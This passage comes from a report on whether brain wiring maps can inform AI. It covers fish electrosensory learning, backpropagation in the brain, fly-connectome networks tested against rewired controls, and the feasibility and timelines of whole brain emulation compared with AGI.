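S + D + G = C

The narrow spikes don't receive D, so their input is:

S + G = C − D

Suppose that, relative to the resting level, a pulse makes S = 2 and D = −5. Learning raises G to 3, which brings the total for broad spikes back to zero (2 − 5 + 3). The total for narrow spikes is then 2 + 3 = 5, the opposite of D. If narrow spikes inhibit an output cell that the pulse excites, this inhibition can cancel the excitation.

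This works only if each MG cell inhibits the right kind of output cell, since the pulse excites some output cells and inhibits others. Muller and colleagues therefore filled 14 MG cells with dye and traced their axons. Cells whose broad spikes the pulse inhibits sent their axons mainly to the layer containing output cells that the pulse excites, while the other class mostly targeted the layer containing output cells that the pulse inhibits. The wiring thus groups MG cells by what they learn. This solves a version of the credit assignment problem, which is how to change cells in the middle of a network so that its final output improves, without the MG cells needing an error signal from the output layer.

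Muller, Abbott and Sawtell (2023) later explained how skin input can affect the two kinds of spike differently. Narrow spikes start in the axon and travel back into the dendrites, where they can trigger broad spikes. Inhibition from the skin input controls how large the narrow spikes are when they reach the dendrites.

Some MG cells change their connections quickly and others slowly, and nobody knew why the circuit needed both. To find out, Krista Perks, Salomon Muller and colleagues mapped the lobe with an electron microscope and published the result in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. The map showed that the circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, according to *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The fast cells adapt sooner but also respond to random noise, while the slow ones keep the prediction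 stable.

A standard averaging formula shows this trade-off. Suppose a cell adds η(s − p) to its prediction p after each pulse of size s. With η = 0.5, it removes 90% of an error within four pulses, but random variation in the pulses makes its prediction fluctuate 58% as much as the pulses do. With η = 0.05, the fluctuation falls to 16%, but removing 90% of the error takes 45 pulses.

The map supplied the pairing, recordings supplied the learning rule and the speeds, and modelling explained why the combination works. Januszewski and Jain, who co-wrote the paper, call the result "the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date". Leonard Maler, a neuroscientist who peer-reviewed the paper, told NPR, "They worked it all out" (Huang, 2026, *Scientists study how the brain of a fish filters out signals*).

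The study somewhat weakens Byrnes's argument, because the map revealed the arrangement of fast and slow cells, which is part of how the circuit learns. But the researchers had unusual advantages. They knew what the circuit predicts, they could replace the pulse with an artificial one, and they had decades of recordings. In most of the cortex, nobody knows what a given neuron is supposed to learn. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute suggests that the findings could help AI models learn new things without forgetting old ones. The idea is worth testing, but cancelling a repetitive signal is a much simpler task than retaining what those models have to remember.

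### Which neurons can carry a teaching signal

Wiring can also rule out learning rules, since a neuron can't use an error signal that never reaches it. In the fly, the connectome shows which dopamine neurons can influence the synapses involved in learning about smells. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds learning to Shiu and colleagues' fly model. In the model, punishment activates a group of dopamine neurons, and their dopamine changes the synapses between the cells that represent the smell and the cells that promote approach or avoidance. After 30 pairings of a smell with punishment, the measure of avoidance rose by 11 spikes per second for that smell but by less than 1.5 for two others. The connectome supplied the pathways but not the learning rule, which the author had to write.

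In the cerebellum, by contrast, each of the main learning cells receives a powerful input called a climbing fibre, which many researchers think carries an error signal. The fish's MG cells have no equivalent input, which is one reason Muller and colleagues concluded that they generate their own error signal. A detailed enough map can show such differences even when nobody has recorded the cells' activity.

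Such discoveries may not be common enough to justify the hopes for AI. According to *Connectomes*, maps of senses other than vision have more often confirmed and completed existing circuit models than produced unexpected ones.

### Whether the brain uses backpropagation

Backpropagation is the obvious candidate for how the cortex learns, because it trains artificial networks well, but it needs connections that brains may not have. Suppose a neuron in the middle of a network connects to two output neurons with weights 3 and −1, and their errors are 0.2 and 0.5. Ignoring the neuron's own response curve, its share of the error is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. To calculate this, the neuron has to receive the two errors through return connections with the same weights, 3 and −1. A chemical synapse carries signals in one direction, so the return connections would be separate synapses, and it is unclear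 what would keep their strengths equal to those of the forward synapses. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

The problem is less serious than it looked when Stephen Grossberg described it in 1987. In feedback alignment, the return connections have fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. In information alignment, the return weights also change, through a partly Hebbian rule. Nayebi and colleagues found that information alignment was about as accurate as ordinary backpropagation on a large image-recognition test. Pure Hebbian rules, by contrast, have not solved hard real-world learning tasks. The cortex could therefore learn from errors without exact backpropagation, and if it does, copying its rule might not improve AI.

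A map could help to settle the dispute in several ways:

| Finding in a map | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No route back from later stages to the neurons that learn | Those neurons use neither backpropagation nor its close relatives |
| Return connections unrelated in strength to the forward ones | Evidence against exact backpropagation |
| Return connections that match the forward ones | Compatible with backpropagation and with alternatives that produce the match through learning |
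| A separate, powerful input to each learning neuron | A teaching signal may arrive through that input |

A match between forward and return connection strengths would be weak evidence for backpropagation. If similar neurons tend to connect in both directions, as Ding and colleagues' results suggest, the strengths would match to some extent even if the feedback carried no errors. Testing whether the match is absent in young animals and develops with training would be more informative.

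Finding the right connections would also not show which of them can change. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) reports that, in simulations of one proposed brain-like circuit, a network in which only one set of connections could change did no better than a linear model. The other connections were present, but they also had to be able to change for the network to do better.

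### What researchers need besides larger maps

Larger maps would capture more of the cortex's feedback connections, which often come from far away. In Dorkenwald and colleagues' sample, almost all the synapses onto the excitatory neurons came from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the sample. But a larger map alone won't distinguish between learning rules that produce similar wiring.

The most useful addition would be to record neurons during learning and then map the same tissue. In a project like MICrONS, researchers could record the same few hundred neurons at widely spaced times while the mouse learned a new task. The map could then show which of those neurons receive feedback and from where.

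Researchers could also map the same region in trained and untrained animals, stopping the training at different stages. Each group would need several animals because wiring varies between individuals. Molecular labels, which expansion microscopy can combine with a map, might show which synapses have changed recently and which have receptors for dopamine. Once researchers have found a possible error pathway in a map, they could silence it and see whether learning stops.

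For the cortex, researchers would still have to know what counts as an error. Brain-machine interfaces offer a way round this. A computer turns the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movements, so the experimenters know exactly how each neuron affects the result. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses simulations to predict how activity should change if a network learns from detailed errors or only from reward. In the simulations, comparing these predictions with the actual changes showed which kind of learning the network used, as long as its feedback differed enough from the ideal. Doing the same experiment in an animal, then mapping the recorded neurons, would give researchers studying the cortex some of the advantages they had with the fish.

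## Tests of brain wiring in artificial networks

Engineers can copy a brain's wiring into an artificial network without knowing how the brain learns, then train the copy with backpropagation. Several teams have done this with maps of fly wiring since 2025. The best evidence that the wiring helps is that one network learned addition and a toy language better than versions of it with scrambled wiring. Another comparison showed no advantage. No network derived from a connectome yet matches good conventional AI on a standard benchmark.

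### Copying the wiring

In a recurrent network, units feed back into each other over time. The network normally has a square matrix of weights, with an entry for every possible connection. To copy a connectome, a programmer multiplies each weight by the matching entry in a mask, which is 1 where the map has a connection and 0 elsewhere, so the network cannot form a connection that the animal lacked.

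Joonghui Cho, Minchan Kang and Daeshik Kim did this with the whole male fly map in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, published in October 2026. Each neuron i has an activity h_i, which changes at every step:

h_i(t+1) = (1 − α) h_i(t) + α tanh(u_i(t) + Σ_j W_ij h_j(t))

W_ij = M_ij θ_ij / √d_i

Here u_i is any external input, M is the mask, θ_ij is the trainable number for the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and d_i is the number of connections that neuron i receives. The tanh function keeps activity between −1 and 1, and α = 0.5 sets how fast old activity fades.

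Suppose a neuron has an activity of 0.1 and four incoming connections. The program divides each θ by √4 = 2. If only two of the sending neurons are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, with θs of 1 and −0.4, the total input is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The neuron's new activity is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × tanh(0.3), or about 0.2.

With 166,700 neurons, the full matrix would have 27.8 billion weights. The mask keeps 25.6 million of them, or about one in 1,100. It records only whether a connection exists, not how many synapses it has or whether it excites or inhibits, so a connection that is inhibitory in the fly can be excitatory in the network.

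### What to compare it with

To show that the fly's wiring helps, researchers have to train a second network that differs only in its wiring. The result depends heavily on how they build it:

| Control | What it shares with the connectome | What beating it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of neurons and connections | The wiring helps, but perhaps only because some neurons have far more connections than others |
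| Degree-preserving rewiring | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | It matters which neurons connect to which |
| Dense network of equal parameter count | Number of trainable weights | Spreading the weights thinly over many neurons helps |

Degree-preserving rewiring swaps the targets of pairs of connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the program connects A to D and C to B instead. Each neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs, but after enough swaps almost nothing else about the original wiring remains. In a random graph the same size as the fly's network, by contrast, every neuron would have roughly 153 inputs, and the fly's highly connected hubs would disappear.

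Swapping connections ignores where neurons are, so the rewired network has many long-distance connections that real brains mostly avoid, and this difference may matter. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) therefore includes a randomised control that matches the fly's total wiring cost. The networks also have to start training on equal terms, because starting weights that suit one wiring diagram may not suit another.

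### Addition with a fly's wiring

In the first of their two tasks, Cho and colleagues trained the network to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. There are 5,151 such problems, counting 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 separately. The team used 3,584 for training and 792 for the final test, and kept reversed pairs in the same set so that the network couldn't memorize the answer to a test problem by training on its reverse. Training could change only the weights of the fly's connections.

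The network with the fly's wiring got 92.77% of the test problems right on average, compared with 67.93% for rewired networks. The four runs with the real wiring scored 97%, 96%, 99% and 79%. The eight runs with rewired networks, which used three different rewirings, scored between 64% and 72%.

When the rewired networks made a mistake, they missed by only about 1.3 on average. They had learned roughly how large the sum should be, but not the exact answer.

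### A hundred-word language

The second task was to describe signals from a fly's legs. The program stimulated 2,837 of the map's leg sensory neurons in 24 groups, one for each combination of six legs and four kinds of signal: touch, taste, movement and pressure. Each signal could also be strong or weak, long or short, and fast or slow. The network received a question such as "What did I feel?" and had to answer with a vocabulary of 100 words. The first part of one correct answer was that strong pressure on the right middle leg happened before weak movement on the right front leg.

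For the main test, the team presented two signals that the network had never received together, in both orders. For each order, they measured the probability the network assigned to each of the two possible descriptions. The network passed only if both correct pairings scored higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen by chance one time in six (16.7%).

The network with the fly's wiring passed 61.59% of these tests, compared with 44.17% for rewired networks. These are averages over four ways of choosing which neurons receive the words and which produce the answer. The fly's wiring beat all four rewired networks whichever way the neurons were chosen.

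Cho and colleagues then trained 20 more rewired networks using the first of these arrangements. The rewired networks scored between 37% and 59%, and the network with the fly's wiring scored 71%, the highest of the 21. If the real wiring were no different from the rewired versions, it would come first by chance about one time in 21, or 4.8%. The team had also used this arrangement to develop their training settings, which may have favored the fly's wiring. The gap between the real and rewired networks was 26 points in this arrangement, compared with 12 to 16 in the other three.

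The network's answers depended on the leg signals. When the team replaced these with signals from a different test, the score with the fly's wiring fell from 61% to 19%, close to chance. But the network had learned some distinctions much better than others. When only the duration of a signal changed, it ranked the right description higher in both cases 59% of the time, compared with 4% when only the speed changed.

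### How much this shows

These are the most favourable results so far for copying a brain's wiring. The advantage is large, the tasks are unrelated to what flies evolved to do, the controls preserve each neuron's number of connections, and all the networks started from random weights.

But the tasks are tiny. The addition network has about 7,000 trainable weights for every training problem, and ordinary computers already add numbers perfectly. The team did not relate either task to a standard AI test. They also had data from only one fly and did few training runs, and a single rewired network's score could vary by 20 points between runs.

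The comparison with conventional AI is weaker still. For the language task, Cho and colleagues trained a dense network of 5,058 units, all connected to each other, with the same number of weights as the fly network. It passed 8.72% of the tests, about half of what guessing would achieve. It had therefore not learned the task, perhaps because the team used training settings they had developed for much sparser networks. Its score is weak evidence of how well a properly tuned conventional network would do.

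A subtler problem with the rewired controls is that they lose nearly all reciprocal connections, in which the receiving neuron also connects back to the sender. These make up 29.9% of connections in the fly but only 0.5% after rewiring. Park, and Talpir and Schneidman, give reasons to think that such side effects could determine the result.

Talpir and Schneidman trained every possible wiring of four neurons and found that wirings with loops of two neurons (reciprocal connections) or three could compute many more functions. In networks of up to 100 neurons, adding more three-neuron loops improved accuracy, especially when connections were sparse. Networks that spread their inputs widely but had no such loops did badly. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that loops act as short-term memory, holding information in the network long enough to be processed again.

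The fly network's lead might therefore come mostly from its many loops. Researchers could test this by comparing the network with a rewired version that keeps its reciprocal connections. If the lead disappeared, engineers could still use the finding, but they wouldn't need a connectome to do so, because a program can generate a random network in which 30% of connections are reciprocal.

### A test in which the advantage vanished

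*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested the fly's wiring in Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system, in which 1.5 million connections share a few hundred trainable strengths. The task was to identify which way an edge was moving.

The starting weights favored the fly's wiring over a random graph, because both networks used weights from an earlier round of training with the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring seemed much better at first, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for the random graph.

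Dhiman then started both networks from new random values of the same kind. The fly's lead disappeared, and the random graph was ahead by 0.002. The fly's network was still slightly less active, which might have meant that real wiring saves energy. When Dhiman replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving rewired graph, that difference disappeared too. Over five rewired graphs with three starting points each, the average error was 0.5155 for the fly's wiring and 0.5172 for the rewired graphs, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs.

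The first comparison is a good warning against trusting weak controls, but the later ones are poor evidence that wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, when the networks had probably learned almost nothing. The correct answer in this task is a direction, given as two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If the program averages the squared error over the two, as is usual, a network that always output zero for both would have an error of 0.5. Both networks had slightly higher errors.

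The rewiring was also incomplete, though this weakness matters less than the short training. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, or about 0.17 per connection. Each swap changes two connections, and some connections change more than once, so roughly 72% of the original wiring should have survived. A control that keeps most of the fly's wiring would be expected to perform much like the fly network. But this doesn't explain why the fly network's lead in error disappeared, because the lead was already gone when Dhiman used the fully random graph.

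### Why the results need not conflict

The two studies measured different things:

| | Cho and colleagues | Dhiman |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Whole male nervous system | Motion-detecting part of the visual system |
| Trainable numbers in the network | 25.6 million | 734 |
| Task | Addition and a toy language | Direction of a moving edge |
| Training | Up to 100 passes through the addition problems, 4 million words and symbols for the language | 5 or 10 steps |
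| Original connections left after rewiring | 0.6% | About 72% |
| Fly's advantage over rewired networks | 17 to 25 percentage points | None |

The fly's wiring might make no difference in the first few training steps but a large difference by the end. It might also help a network where every connection learns separately, but not one where connections share their strengths. Cho and colleagues' controls used fresh starting weights and thorough rewiring, so they would have met both of Dhiman's objections. Their result is therefore the stronger of the two, though nobody has yet repeated it with another map.

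Rewiring can also give the control an advantage over the real wiring. Park evolved simulated animals that searched for food by smell, using a simplified fly brain with 512 groups of neurons. By the last generation tested, animals with the real wiring did worse than animals with rewired brains. In the fly, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons goes directly to the neurons that control movement. Standard rewiring raised this to about 10.6%, giving the control a shortcut from smelling food to moving towards it.

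When Park rewired only the brain's interior and left its connections to the senses and muscles unchanged, the fly's wiring and the control performed about equally well. Adding the shortcut to the fly's wiring raised fitness in all ten repetitions. Rewiring the same connections without creating shortcuts had no such effect.

Cho and colleagues' rewired networks have similar shortcuts. The shortest route from the leg sensors to an output neuron averages 2.55 steps in the fly and 1.38 after rewiring. A shortcut helps an animal that only has to react to a smell, but it may be useless or harmful in a task that requires remembering which leg was touched first. The fly's wiring could therefore perform better than the same kind of rewired network in one experiment and worse in another.

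A more convincing test would use control networks that preserve the reciprocal connections and the routes from the senses, and would train every network until it stopped improving. Researchers could also repeat the test with the newly released map of a female fly. If the wiring of both flies outperformed these controls, it would be much harder to attribute the result to luck or to controls that were at a disadvantage.

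### Image recognition and chess with fixed wiring

In reservoir computing, researchers leave the network's connections fixed and train only the layers that feed signals in and read answers out. The fixed network mixes the inputs into complicated patterns of activity, like the ripples from stones thrown into a pond, and the output layer learns to interpret them. Even random wiring can work well, because the patterns only have to be varied enough.

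Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, built a reservoir from the wiring of a fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They based the size of each fixed weight on the number of synapses and its sign on the predicted chemical messenger. The reservoir recognised 98% of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test, compared with 97% for a similar network with a random fixed middle layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the reservoir scored 58% and the random network 52%.

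These are modest improvements over a weak baseline, and the study has no rewired control. Two of its other results also suggest that the exact wiring isn't very important. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the network up to fivefold by adding neurons with randomly drawn connections that followed the larva's overall statistics, its score on the photographs kept rising. And with little training data, feeding the images in through 26 sensory neurons related to breathing worked better than using 29 related to sight. If the network's performance depended on the larva's visual circuits, one would expect the sight neurons to work better.

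The team also tested the reservoir on chess puzzles, which required finding the whole correct sequence of moves. A small trained network first converted each position into numbers for the fly reservoir. The combined system, with fewer than 233,000 trainable parameters, solved 59% of puzzles after learning from 10,000 games and 63% after a million. A larger version with about 2 million parameters beat a transformer of the same size.

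The headline figure of 91.7% came from adding a search that looks six moves ahead. With this search, the system beat a 9-million-parameter transformer that had none. Chess programs have searched ahead for decades, and it is unknown how much of the win came from the search. Yu and colleagues don't report results with the fly part scrambled or removed, so the wiring's contribution is unclear.

Other reservoir studies have used connectomes for memory tasks and for predicting chaotic systems, but according to *Connectome-to-Function* (2026), they have mainly tested fixed maps or simple rewired versions. The results are mixed. Cho and colleagues cite a study by McAllister and others in which small pieces of the fly's wiring performed about as well as random reservoirs, but were more robust to losing neurons and performed better for a given total connection strength. Evolution would plausibly have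 favoured saving resources and surviving damage, even where they don't raise a test score.

### Walking and robot navigation

The fly's wiring might help most with tasks that flies perform. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* describes a controller called FlyGM, whose weights stay fixed at values based on synapse counts and signs. Training adjusts the properties of each neuron and the rules that turn its inputs into activity. The controller first learned to imitate an existing conventional controller for the simulated fly, then improved by trial and error.

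On the sharpest turn in the team's comparison of controllers, FlyGM pointed an average of 8.29 degrees away from the right direction, compared with 13.55 degrees for a rewired network, 13.90 for a conventional network and 125 for a random graph. The comparison with the rewired network isn't quite fair, because all of that network's connections had the same strength. When the team removed the strengths and signs from FlyGM as well, its error rose to 11.00 degrees. About half of FlyGM's advantage over the rewired network therefore came from the synapse counts and signs, and about half from the pattern of connections.

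The fly's wiring also did better on straight walking, where the error without connection strengths and signs was 4.91 degrees, against 7.84 for the rewired network. This supports the idea that a fly's brain is well arranged for controlling a fly's body, but it is weaker evidence that the wiring would help elsewhere. FlyGM also needs more memory and computing time per step than the conventional controllers, and it was first trained using one of them.

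*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) adds a laser range-finder to FLYNN, a robot navigation network based on the fly's wiring, by feeding 32 distance measurements into what its makers call the whisker pathway. The network performed especially well with a complete loss of vision, unfamiliar textures and flickering images. MobileNet, a compact network and one of two conventional ones tested, did better when only the left eye failed. The conventional networks needed 2.9 and 4.6 times as many arithmetic operations per step as FLYNN. Such savings could matter in a small robot, but the results still need to be checked with repeated training runs, realistic sensor noise and a physical robot.

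### What the MICrONS programme gave AI

IARPA set up the MICrONS programme (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) partly to improve machine learning by working out which algorithms the cortex uses. Neuroscientists now widely use its map and recordings, but no leading AI system is publicly known to use an algorithm that came from the programme.

So far, AI has arguably contributed more to MICrONS than MICrONS has to AI. Neural networks traced the cells and found the synapses, and Ding and colleagues used another network to help interpret the wiring.

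Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, tried to use the data for machine learning directly. They built recurrent networks of 312 units, each corresponding to a mouse neuron, and trained them on three simple decision tasks. In one, for example, the network had to respond to one signal and do nothing after another. The researchers used three kinds of information from the mouse:

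- how similarly the neurons had responded to videos, which set the starting weights;
- where the neurons were in the brain, which made connections between distant units more costly;
- how the neurons were connected, which contributed to a penalty based on how easily signals travel through the network.

A network with all three scored 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% on the tasks. A plain recurrent network scored 62.5% on the first and about 50% on the other two, which is no better than guessing.

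Most of the gain came from the starting weights, which were based on recordings of activity rather than the map. Real positions also helped, while the penalty that used the connections had the smallest and least consistent effect. When Shakiba and colleagues shuffled the starting weights among pairs of neurons, the networks did about as well as before. This suggests that something about the overall mixture of strong and weak connections mattered, rather than which neurons had the strong ones. But this is uncertain, because performance fell in another test that drew new weights from the same overall distribution.

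The plain network's failure may also exaggerate the improvement. These tasks are generally easy for recurrent networks, so a baseline still at chance after ten passes through the training data probably needed better settings. The study is a reasonable first use of the mouse wiring data, but engineers could look for better starting weights without such data.

### Results on standard benchmarks

No connectome-derived network is competitive with the best conventional AI on a standard benchmark. The nearest attempt is FlyVision, an image-recognition network that Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) describe in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*. They tested it on ImageNet, where a network has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories:

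| | FlyVision, best version | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Parameters | 3.7 million | 11.7 million |
| Operations per image | About 15 billion | 3.6 billion |

ResNet18 is a small network designed in 2015, and the best image classifiers have scored above 90% on ImageNet for several years. FlyVision comes close to ResNet18's accuracy with a third of the parameters, but it needs about four times as much computation because it processes each image repeatedly. Other networks are comparably small. MobileNetV2, which Google designed for phones in 2018, has about 3.4 million parameters and scores about 72% with less than a tenth of FlyVision's computation.

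FlyVision did better than ResNet18 on chest X-rays, sorting them into four categories with 92.8% accuracy against 91.6%. It was behind again on photographs of skin diseases, with 63.8% against 66.2%.

It is also doubtful how much of FlyVision comes from a connectome. It borrows general features from the fly, such as separate pathways for spots that are brighter and darker than their surroundings, and feedback within each stage of processing. It doesn't copy the fly's connections neuron by neuron. Biologists had described the fly's light and dark pathways by 2010, long before anyone mapped its whole brain. The study doesn't test versions of FlyVision with these features removed or scrambled, so it can't show which of them help.

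These networks are also all very small by the standards of current AI. The one based on the wiring of the fly's whole nervous system has 25.6 million weights and a vocabulary of 100 words. None of the studies tested its network on the benchmarks that developers use for large language models.

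## Whether brain emulation could arrive before other advanced AI

Whole brain emulation would copy far more of a brain than the networks described so far. It could in principle produce a general intelligence without anyone having worked out how the brain learns, but it needs so much data that other kinds of AGI will very probably arrive first.

### From a scan to a running brain

To emulate a brain, researchers scan it, reconstruct its wiring, assign equations to each neuron and synapse, and run the result on computers, connected to a real or virtual body. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, treats the scan and the equations as separate problems, both of which must be solved before an emulation can run.

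The equations have to cover very different timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and physiologists have known the basic equations for decades. Over seconds, a busy synapse can weaken or strengthen. Over minutes and hours, learning changes synaptic weights, and over days and weeks, synapses appear and disappear. Researchers know less about each of these processes than about the faster one before it.

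A model with only the fast equations has frozen weights, so it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, argues in Asimov Press that a real emulation must also include hormones and similar signals, some cells other than neurons, and changes in wiring. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

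### What a mouse and a human would need

These figures come from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. The computing rows assume very simple model neurons.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres, two bytes per voxel | 1,000 petabytes | 2–2.8 million petabytes |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
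| Computer memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| Cost of a first convincing emulation | about $1 billion | tens of billions of dollars |

Recording brain activity is furthest from what emulating a mammal would require. The largest mouse recordings measure about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. That is one 7,000th of the figure in the table. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. Modellers will have to infer most of its activity from its structure.

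Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain differ by a factor of more than 10,000. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from Wellcome's figures for the mouse to $20–59 trillion, most of it for human proofreading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that if software did the proofreading, electron microscopy would cost around $100 billion and expansion microscopy perhaps $4 billion. The $4 billion would pay for about 16,000 microscopes running for a year, but the estimate assumes that engineers can combine the best current tissue preparation with microscopes that are 56 times faster but don't yet have the necessary resolution.

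Mineault and colleagues also suggest that barcoding neurons could cut the cost of mapping a human brain to below $1 billion within ten years, but donated brains can't make the barcodes.

Researchers could discard most of the raw data. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes 100 bits to describe, the full description comes to about 2 petabytes, a millionth the size of the images.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, according to Asimov Press. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. It mainly tested the hardware, since the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

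More realistic neurons would need more memory. The memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour. This is probably too low, because the memo also estimates that the state of the synapses would take up 3–5 petabytes. Unless programmers can compress that data, it would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. But even 62,500 chips would be less than 0.2% of the AI computing power that the memo expects to exist by the end of 2026. A well-funded project could therefore get enough hardware long before anyone has the brain data to run on it.

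### Why copying may require understanding

Byrnes's main objection to emulation is that nobody can copy a brain blindly. A cell contains far too much to measure and simulate in full, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. A molecule that a neuron releases might be a signal to its neighbours or just waste, and a scan can't show which. In Byrnes's view, simulating any part of the brain requires four things:

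1. Observations that constrain the answer, such as connectomes, recordings and the effects of injuries.
2. An idea of what that part of the brain is for.
3. An algorithm that could plausibly do that job.
4. Enough hours of work to fit the other three together.

The researchers who explained how the elephantnose fish ignores its own pulses had all four.

Anyone who understood the human cortex well enough to emulate it would know how it learns, and could then build brain-like AGI with less work than an emulation. An engineer building the AGI can replace a part that nobody understands with anything that does the same job, as a cochlear implant replaces part of the ear without imitating its cells. An emulation needs the brain's own version of every part that matters, as well as the contents of a particular brain.

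Byrnes allows that brain emulation and other advanced AI could become possible at about the same time in one situation, if a complete human connectome had already been recorded when somebody figured out how the cortex works. With luck and very good secrecy, there might then be a few years in which only emulations existed. But emulation could still arrive later if the scan lacked a crucial measurement, or if the person's memories didn't translate into a form that computers can run efficiently.

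The spiking model of the fly brain is partial evidence against Byrnes's argument, because Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which neurons trigger feeding without first working out the circuit's algorithm. However, feeding is an innate reflex, and the model doesn't learn. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for the cortex, where an emulation that couldn't learn would be much less valuable.

### Measurement and machine learning instead of understanding

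Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is betting that measuring a brain in enough detail will be sufficient to emulate it. Its *Announcement* (2026) calls the fly's success "great for the feasibility of full emulation" because so much of the behaviour came from the wiring. But the 91% accuracy it quotes matches Shiu and colleagues' overall score on a few reflexes, and success on those is weak evidence that emulation would work for a mammal that learns.

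Mineault and colleagues describe a more careful version of the plan. Laboratories can already measure a single neuron's electrical behaviour, its shape and the genes it uses. After doing this for many neurons of each type, researchers could train a program to predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance in a scan, then apply the program to every cell in a brain. Other programs would estimate synaptic weights from the size of synapses. These relationships vary a lot, and nobody has established them for most types of cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to test the approach on worms, flies and fish, where researchers can check the predictions against recordings of most of the brain.

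Machine learning might well be good enough to model the fast responses, but the data needed to model learning hardly exist. The memo proposes an enormous set of experiments in which technicians grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them after a chosen time and measure what has changed. Each neuron can be measured only once, because measuring destroys it. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain.

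Small mistakes in the learning rules could have large effects. Tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo's author expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to become less and less like the original person, much as someone might change after taking drugs for a long time.

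If brute force worked, Byrnes would be wrong that emulation requires understanding, but emulation still might not come first. The experiments would produce a formula for the brain's learning rule, fitted to data. AI developers could try that formula in their own networks before anybody had scanned a human brain, though it might not help them, since a rule for single synapses may work only inside circuits like the brain's.

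### Emulation dates and AGI dates

Eon's timelines are the most ambitious. In March 2026 the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross expected people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon was raising money at the time, which is a reason to discount both timelines.

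The mouse deadline looks unrealistic. Imaging a mouse brain takes about 100 years of electron microscope time, so Eon would need roughly 80 microscopes running from now until March 2028, which would leave no time to trace the neurons or build the model. A much faster microscope would change this calculation. Byrnes, who has talked to people at Eon, thinks they are serious and might succeed at scanning, but doubts they can turn the scan into a working brain.

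Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, if someone invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people rather than reproduce one person's memories.

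AGI forecasts are much earlier. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", said in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Emulation would come first only if Eon kept to its schedule and other AI progress slowed sharply, or if other AI stalled for decades. If Byrnes is right, brain-like AGI might arrive before an emulation even after a long stall in today's methods.

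More money could make emulation arrive sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and the memo puts its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. Spending on the AI industry's scale would surely help, but Schons doubts that either money or AI can speed up every step, because technicians still have to preserve, slice and stain tissue, and chemical reactions take time.

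However, emulation could follow soon after AGI. The memo assumes that very capable AI would remove the need for human proofreading and design better experiments. Working out the neurons' equations would then take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human would take another 2 to 4 months. Done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months, and the author thinks more than a year is realistic.

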